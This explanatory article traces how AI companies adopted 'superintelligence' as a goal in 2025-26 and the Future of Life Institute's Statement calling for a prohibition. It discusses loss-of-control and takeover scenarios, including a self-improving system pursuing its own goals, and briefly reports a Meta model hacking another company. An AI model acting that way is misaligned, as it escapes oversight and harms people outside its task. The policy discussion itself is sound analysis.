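# The AI industry's adoption of the word "superintelligence" in 2025 and the Statement on Superintelligence

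## What "superintelligence" meant before 2025, and why official bodies said "frontier"

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. For a long time, the word was used mostly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few AI researchers. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta and other companies named superintelligence as their goal. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's official name for all AI.

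From 2023, governments used the milder term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and so did AI companies in their joint safety promises.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

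Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. In the first sentence of the paper, he made human survival depend on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) later quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity*. In the same extract, Good forecast that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which nobody did. His guess that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading models are very large artificial neural networks.

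The word "superintelligence" gets much of its present meaning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied it to any mind that "greatly exceeds" people's cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition excludes a chess program, which outplays people in only one domain, and a machine that only matches a good professional. It doesn't specify how the machine works, who controls it or what it is for.

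Bostrom's reasons for worry were separate from his definition of superintelligence. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, and that a wide range of goals would give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Someone who rejects those arguments can still accept his definition and look forward to superintelligence.

Some people in the industry used the word well before 2025. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years. Sutskever left in 2024 to co-found a start-up called Safe Superintelligence.

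### AGI and frontier AI

The industry more often called its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Definitions vary between companies, and sometimes within one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* states the same mission but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

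The two wordings differ more than they seem to. An economist could at least try to check the charter's test against a list of occupations, but it is hard to see how anyone would check whether a system is "generally smarter". Read broadly, that phrase also covers much of what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

Frontier AI is defined by comparison with other models rather than with humans. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gives the standard official definition: highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

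At a drug company with frontier AI, chemists can ask the best model available to read papers and suggest compounds, then check its work. If the company had AGI in the charter's sense, it could hand most of its jobs, including those of its chemists, accountants and lawyers, to software that does them better. A superintelligence would be far better than the whole staff of the company, its competitors and its regulator at practically all of their intellectual work.

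A model also stops being frontier AI when newer models overtake it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was frontier AI that year but no longer is. A system that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, however, would still meet it after a rival released something stronger.

### The two letters of 2023

GPT-4 also prompted the first of two public appeals that shaped the later argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014, says it works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies, and it campaigns on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of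 modern machine learning, and Elon Musk signed the letter, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern, so that those experts could speak more freely.

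The heads of the three best-known laboratories signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI and later head of Microsoft AI, also signed, as did two co-founders of Musk's xAI.

It probably helped that the Center for AI Safety's sentence asked for no specific action. Executives could agree that extinction risk deserved priority while continuing their work, whereas FLI had asked their companies to stop training their next models. Neither appeal relied on the word "superintelligence". FLI used GPT-4 to define its limit, and the Center for AI Safety referred only to "AI".

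### How "frontier" became the official word

The companies adopted the term "frontier" that summer. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice (Anthropic, 2023). The joint announcement, also published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large and versatile machine-learning system that must "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced one. The British definition of that October avoids the problem by using "match or exceed".

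The British government adopted the word "frontier" on 7 September 2023, when it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had announced £100 million earlier that year for the taskforce, a team of AI researchers inside the science department. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) justified the new name by the risks it meant to test for. It said a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that grew better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. In the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), given to Parliament on 19 September, ministers similarly linked the name to systems that could endanger public safety and global security.

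A foundation model is a technical category: a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. "Frontier" describes how a model ranks against others, whatever technique it uses, so the word would still apply if the method changed. The October paper expected new methods to emerge.

That UK government paper, published a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, also comes closest to giving an official argument for the choice of words. It drew on consultations with more than 50 experts, who did not agree about AGI. Estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Because experts also defined AGI differently, the paper predicts disputes over whether any given system has reached it. It adds that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that a reputation for powerful models attracts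 investment.

Their main point was that danger comes from what a model can do and how people use it. A model may be far better than people at one dangerous task while lagging behind them at many others. Such a model would not count as AGI but would still need watching. They concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive".

This is a good argument. The paper makes it about AGI, but by inference it applies at least as well to superintelligence, which is further off and no easier to measure. The paper, which is marked as not being a statement of government policy, uses the milder word without dismissing the extreme case. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, while reporting that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

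At the next summit, the word appeared in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of company promises that the UK government first published on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, made the original commitments, according to the full text kept by AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

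Each of the sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Still, the companies had accepted in principle that there are systems they should not build, without mentioning superintelligence. Because the limit depends on risk, a system could reach it long before it outperformed people at everything.

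### From "safety" to "security"

In November 2023 the British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States soon set up an institute with the same name. Both dropped "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025.

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the new name, AI Security Institute, reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

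Kyle also insisted that its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The record mostly supports Hogarth. His advisory board in September 2023 included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. But the progress report that named the board also promised "social evaluations" of frontier models, with help from a nonprofit that works on collective decision-making. The 2025 announcement has nothing comparable, though it still uses the term "frontier AI".

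The American change was sharper in tone. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security for too long. The center would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and would help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The statement usually refers to "commercial AI systems" and does not use the word "frontier".

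Carvao (2025), an opinion piece on the renaming, described it as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's words support much of that reading. The center's list of tasks supports it less, because the center kept the job of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But the department narrowed the kinds of danger that counted by telling the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which excluded the risks of systems that nobody had built. By June 2025, the American government's main AI testing body therefore had little reason to talk about superintelligence, in the same months that the companies it tested were adopting the word.

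### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 2025: Sam Altman writes that OpenAI is turning its aim beyond AGI, to superintelligence.
- 14 February 2025: The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- June 2025: Meta forms a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang.
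- 22 October 2025: FLI publishes the Statement. Castanet, in *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, reports signatories from Bengio to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.
- March 2026: FLI, trade unions and religious groups endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it repeats the call to halt the race to superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in.
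- April 2026: Altman publishes new principles for OpenAI, in which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds less emphasis on AGI than in the 2018 charter.
- 8 September 2026: Alex Sobel MP introduces a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK. The campaigner Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the world's first, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation in the US.
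- 24 September 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives FLI's response to calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination.
- 28 September 2026: Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, answers for FLI a joint statement by heads of state, who still say "frontier" in their title, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".
- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs the executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".
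- 5 November 2026: Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, gives FLI's reaction to the US Senate midterm results.

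## The companies' case for naming superintelligence as their goal

Between January and November 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft's AI division each announced that their company was working towards superintelligence. All four thought it was becoming achievable and expected it to greatly speed up science. They disagreed about who should direct it and how to keep it safe.

### The announcements of 2025

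OpenAI was the first of these companies to name the goal. In "Reflections", a post on his personal blog dated 5 January, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Most of the post is about ChatGPT's growth and the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023, with two paragraphs on superintelligence near the end.

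A remark Altman made in December 2024 helps to explain the change. Time quotes him as guessing that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. On that view, AGI would change daily life little at first, so the largest benefits would have to come from what came after it. In "The Gentle Singularity", posted on 10 June 2025, he described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

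Meta followed on 30 June, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) reported on the memo that day, and Fortune (2025) then printed it in full. The new organisation combined Meta's existing AI teams with a laboratory for its next generation of models. Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, took charge of products and applied research.

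The memo gives the aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". It mostly explains why Meta could achieve this: its business can pay for more computing power than smaller laboratories can, its products reach billions of people, and it leads the market in AI glasses. Zuckerberg also wrote that the new models should "get to the frontier in the next year or so", which implies that Meta's existing models were not at the frontier. A month later, he gave his reasons for wanting superintelligence in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July.

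On 24 September Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave a speech at a conference in Hangzhou about the path to what he called artificial superintelligence. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. TechNode (2025) also reported Wu's roadmap, and Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the whole speech in English. Alibaba's (2025) own English summary of the conference, published five days later, covered new models and a 380-billion-yuan investment plan (about $53 billion) but did not mention superintelligence. The goal is certainly Wu's, but it is harder to tell how far it guides the rest of the company.

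On 6 November, two weeks after FLI published the Statement, Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) introduced a new Microsoft superintelligence team under his leadership. He uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. Microsoft started late because, according to Fortune (2025), its earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) tied the new team to the renegotiation of that agreement.

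### The claim that superintelligence is near

Much of the executives' evidence is that AI has started to help build AI, the first step in the loop Good described in 1965. Altman wrote in June 2025 that scientists were already reporting two or three times their former productivity. He thought speeding up AI research might be AI's most significant use, because progress would be much faster if the field could do ten years' work in a year or a month. He called the current state a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's loop, but granted that no system was yet rewriting its own code unaided.

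Zuckerberg made a similar claim more briefly in his July letter. He wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, but he gave no example.

Wu described a more specific route, in three stages. In the first, models learn from text people have put online. In the second, which he thought had already begun, they use software tools and write code to carry out tasks people set them. In the third, they improve themselves and surpass people. He thought models still lacked two abilities they would need for the third stage. They would have to improve their own training by building the infrastructure, refining the data and upgrading the model's design, and they would have to get raw data directly from the physical world instead of relying on what people have written about it.

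He illustrated the second need with a car company planning next year's model. Its managers rely on customer surveys and internal debate, and an AI system that sees only those surveys is no better placed than they are. With all the underlying data on the vehicle, Wu said, AI could design a far better car than they could. This is a forecast, but it at least identifies lack of data as an obstacle, whereas Altman wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

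None of the four companies' 2025 documents gives a date for superintelligence or a test for recognising it, so it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Altman did give dates for some lesser advances, such as systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. His confidence had grown by July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, and that this was the first time in more than a decade he had considered "the next thing".

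The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, took Altman's forecast seriously but was not reassured. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanked Altman for publishing his views, then accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be well when, by default, it would not. If superintelligence is close, Bostrom's worry becomes more pressing and companies have a reason to prepare, but that doesn't by itself justify going ahead.

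### The promise of science and abundance

The second argument is about benefits. "With superintelligence, we can do anything else", Altman wrote in January 2025. In later posts, he argued that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress. He wrote that the price of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year, and that once machines could build data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. He added that robots might run whole supply chains, from mining to manufacturing, and so build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

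Wu expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to supply "super scientists" who would work on medicine, new materials, clean energy and the climate. Zuckerberg wrote that 200 years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology had steadily freed them to do other things.

Suleyman offered the most concrete result. He reported that a Microsoft system had solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints in every issue, while human doctors solve about 20% at best. This is a strong reason to want better diagnostic software but a weaker one to want superintelligence, because the system does one kind of work. Suleyman himself argued that a series of specialised systems could deliver much of the benefit while being easier to control. Others in the industry would need to show that the largest gains depend on a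 machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, and none of these documents makes that case.

Altman also raised the problem of who would benefit from abundance in "Three Observations", a February 2025 post. He wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power, but also thought that just lowering the price of AI might be enough.

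### The claim that someone must build it well

The companies' third argument largely assumes that superintelligence will arrive. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes a July 2026 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". If someone is going to build it anyway, a company that believes it has a better plan than its rivals has good reason to try to build it first. The argument fails if governments could stop everyone from building it, and the companies and the supporters of a prohibition disagree most clearly on this point.

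The companies' plans differ a good deal. Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, by which he meant guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also defended releasing systems gradually, so that society could adapt and developers could learn from use.

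Suleyman was the most worried of the four. He asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that nobody he had met, in any laboratory or government, had "a reassuring answer". Because such a system would keep changing, people would have to keep controlling it forever. His response was to build a system with restricted autonomy and a narrower job. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

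Suleyman also identified the main difficulty with his plan, which is that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. A cautious Microsoft would then fall behind, and another developer would build the kind of superintelligence he fears. He wrote that companies and governments would need to coordinate to solve this problem, but he did not propose how.

Wu said almost nothing on the subject. He asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than theirs, and said Alibaba was optimistic. The rest of his answer was about productivity, with agents and robots working in every household and factory.

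### Individual power or central automation

In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's plan with that of others in the industry who, he said, want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to use for their own purposes, such as starting a business or becoming a better friend.

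Zuckerberg named no other company. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because its charter emphasizes economically valuable work. But on access, at least, Altman wanted much the same thing as Zuckerberg. Five months before Zuckerberg's letter, Altman wrote that everyone should have "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine". In June he added that the industry was building something "extremely personalized" and easy for anyone to use.

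They differed more over jobs. Altman expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear and thought a much richer society could consider policies it could never have afforded before. That is closer to the dole that Zuckerberg described, although Altman also expected people to find new things to do. Zuckerberg thought people would stay at the centre of economic life. In 2026 he argued that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent very valuable new things, he reasoned, it makes more sense to use computing power for that than to automate jobs people already do.

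This depends on invention paying better than automation, and Meta's own accounts suggest the opposite for now. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Meta's automated advertising suite, Advantage+, had reached an annual revenue rate above $75 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The suite does work that human media buyers used to do. Its revenue shows that a company committed to empowering individuals can still find automation very profitable, though one product can't establish what superintelligence would be used for.

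### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long letter published on 10 August 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. PPC Land counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in the letter, 23 of "balance of power" and 12 of "alignment". The letter gives no technical method for achieving alignment.

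In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg had treated safety as a separate matter. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In the new letter, he presents wide distribution as the main safety measure. He argues that because people want incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others', so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that perfecting one system is the wrong goal, and that safety should come from many people and businesses having their own agents, which would pursue different ends and hold each other in check.

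He offers three thought experiments. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people could repair every system. A single business with superintelligence would crush its competitors, but an economy full of such businesses would be more dynamic.

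He is surely right that concentration is dangerous, and Altman shares the concern. A laboratory that kept its most powerful model to itself would have an advantage that nobody outside could check, however good its intentions. But each example compares one person having superintelligence with everyone having it equally. PPC Land points out that the letter omits the case in between, where access is broad but unequal.

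Meta's own plan would probably produce that case. The company promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. An auction measures value by what people can pay, though Zuckerberg says this one will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". A tenant with the free lawyer could face a property company in court that has bought a thousand times as much computing power. Both sides would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the property company's could examine far more precedents and test far more arguments.

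Altman's "Three Observations" offers a rough way to estimate how much the extra computing power would help. He wrote that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of intelligence. Taken alone, that would keep a rich user's lead modest. But he also claimed that the value of extra intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Even exponential growth would cancel out the logarithm, so in the simplest case a hundred times the spending would bring a hundred times the value. Faster growth would widen the gap further. These are rules of thumb about the economy as a whole, and Altman gave no figures for the second. If they are even roughly right, giving everyone some superintelligence would not by itself give everyone comparable power.

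In the courtroom example, two excellent lawyers produce a fair result because both have to obey a judge and follow the same rules, a condition Zuckerberg does not discuss. Rival agents likewise check each other usefully only if something keeps their competition within bounds. The letter says that important "legal and safety boundaries" apply to personal agents, but it says much more about the danger of central control than about who would set and enforce those boundaries.

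On security, Zuckerberg does not argue for equality. He writes that society must ensure defenders "always have a greater balance of power and resources" than criminals. He proposes that AI companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses before the public release. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on a deliberately unequal distribution, with the state ahead of everyone else.

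The argument is weakest for biological weapons. Giving everyone hacking skills might make software safer, because system owners can use those skills to repair their systems. Giving everyone the skill to design pathogens has no such obvious benefit, since people can't quickly make themselves immune to a new disease. Zuckerberg admits he is less certain here. He proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples start to appear, but if a disease spreads easily, the first example could already be a catastrophe.

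He also redefines alignment, saying that most laboratories use it to impose a central set of values, whereas Meta's agents should share their users' goals. He argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the companies must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. A year earlier, Altman had called social media feeds misaligned AI because they are very good at keeping people scrolling, by overriding what those people want in the long run. Billions of people use these feeds anyway, many of them on Meta's own platforms, so wide adoption doesn't show that a product is aligned with its users' interests.

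Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, agreed that people should have AI in their own hands but did not trust Zuckerberg to bring it about, because he saw Meta's history as one of consolidation and control. The letter partly addresses this concern, since Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This does limit Zuckerberg's discretion, but he acknowledges in the same passage that Meta is founder-controlled, and founders with that much control can usually replace directors.

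Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the plan in his letter. If an AI system learned to improve its own efficiency and got 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, a laboratory with just 1% of the world's computing power would have about as much effective capacity as everyone else combined. Its system could become the single dominant superintelligence that the plan is meant to prevent.

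His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while reserving the large majority of it for tasks that people direct. He accepts that a self-improving system would pursue its own goals, and thinks this need not be harmful as long as people hold most of the power. Suleyman, who wants AI to be "subordinate" and controllable, would presumably reject that. The plan also requires these companies to discover or copy each new improvement before the leader can exploit it. Zuckerberg believes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. But he also argues, in warning against delaying American models, that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable", and a rapidly self-improving system could presumably do more in two months than any company can today.

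## The case for prohibition: the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a paragraph of context and a 30-word demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in". Its leading supporters argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that controllable AI tools would provide much of what the companies promise.

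### The text, clause by clause

In the context paragraph, FLI first credits the benefits of AI to "tools". It then says that many AI companies have "the stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. FLI describes this as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Because FLI cited the companies' own goal, it did not have to argue that superintelligence was possible or close. It could point doubters to what Altman and Zuckerberg had written a few months earlier.

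FLI says this goal has "raised concerns" ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. Signatories don't have to share all of these concerns, so someone who fears for jobs can sign the same text as someone who expects extinction.

The prohibition would cover development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept it inside the laboratory. It also has no expiry date, and the words "not lifted before" would let governments keep it in place even after both conditions were met.

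The first condition concerns what developers will do as well as what is technically possible. Even if a mathematician proved that a safe superintelligence could exist, scientists would still have to agree that the companies would build it that way. But the signatories ask for consensus, not proof. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (posted as thezvi) that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thought developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

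FLI did not specify which public has to agree to satisfy the second condition, or how anyone would measure its agreement. A parliament could vote or a pollster could survey people, and the result might differ between the country that builds the system and the other countries it affects. Companies could also try to win the public's agreement through advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, recalled hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" to avoid an angry public blocking it.

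FLI also left out a starting date, a body to enforce the prohibition and a technical threshold. The missing threshold is probably the most serious omission, because the definition describes only a finished superintelligence. A regulator would have to stop a project before it got that far, and the Statement gives no way to tell when. FLI's descriptions of the finished system also vary. Its launch press release refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would cover weaker systems than the definition's "essentially all". TIME reported a third version, a system that surpasses human performance on all useful tasks.

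According to TIME, the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a broad set of signatories, although Aguirre, FLI's executive director, thought real change would need regulation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), published seven months earlier, proposed that governments track and set hard caps on the computing power developers use to train and run AI. Security features in specialised chips could help to enforce the caps, since only a handful of companies make those chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they had not been negligent, and would have to give extensive guarantees of safety before starting work.

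The Statement includes none of these measures. Including them would have given anyone who disliked one a reason not to sign. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, signed the Statement even though he would have written it differently. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended the lack of detail by comparing the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public appeal, but legislators eventually had to choose an age, and they would have to choose an equivalent threshold for superintelligence.

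FLI said it wanted to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". It took much of this wording from the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement of May 2023 had a similar aim. A view becomes common knowledge only when the people who hold it know that the others hold it too. An engineer who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet if she believes she is alone, and a public list of names can show her that she isn't. Aguirre told TIME that "the beliefs are already there", but he thought people did not feel free to state them.

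However, opposing a rush is a milder position than wanting a prohibition, and some signatories' comments support only the milder position. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger". Prince Harry wrote that the test of progress would be "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer". Many people who oppose a ban would agree with both comments.

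### Who signed

FLI announced the Statement in a press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026). FLI's website now dates the release 27 March 2026, but it dates from the launch, since AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quoted it on 22 October 2025.

The AI scientists include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. The Nobel laureates from other fields include the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

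Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed the statement, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, both from the American right, signed the statement. Seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed, as did former Irish president Mary Robinson and several British and European parliamentarians. The best-known business signatories are Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin's Richard Branson. Many of the other famous signatories are entertainers, among them Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Prince Harry and the Duchess of Sussex signed too.

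The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and Transformer highlighted the mix in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Tegmark said earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". FLI had sought a broad group, and Castanet reported that the organisers included Bannon and Beck among the signatories to appeal to Trump's political movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. The timing may have helped, since Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted growing unease about AI among some of Trump's ardent supporters.

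The scientific case rests on a much smaller group of signatories, because actors and bishops' advisers can't settle whether superintelligence is controllable. The others matter more to the second condition, strong public buy-in, because they reach audiences that computer scientists don't. They also had their own complaints. Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and "make zillions of dollars serving ads", which companies can build with AI far short of superintelligence.

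None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta appears on FLI's lists of prominent signatories. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* had listed Altman and Hassabis as signatories in 2023, but signing the new text would have meant opposing their own companies' plans.

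Some of their employees did sign. At the launch, TIME found one signatory then working at OpenAI, Leo Gao. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* later listed researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well, without giving numbers. It also named two executives from smaller AI companies, Peng Zhang and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque.

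Leaders of the large laboratories have since signed a weaker request. In July 2026, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked government to help build tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### How many signed

On launch day, AFP and TIME reported more than 700 signatories. TechSpot soon reported over 800, and Gizmodo more than 1,300. By the evening of 22 October, FLI was announcing more than 15,000, as members of the public added their names to those it had gathered in advance.

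Mowshowitz recorded 32,214 signatures later that month, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. FLI's newsletter from around the end of October gave the total as "over 65,000" in its headline and "almost 65,000" in its text. A copy of the Statement's website from 26 July 2026 shows 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. If these figures are right, about nine-tenths of the signatures arrived in roughly the first ten days.

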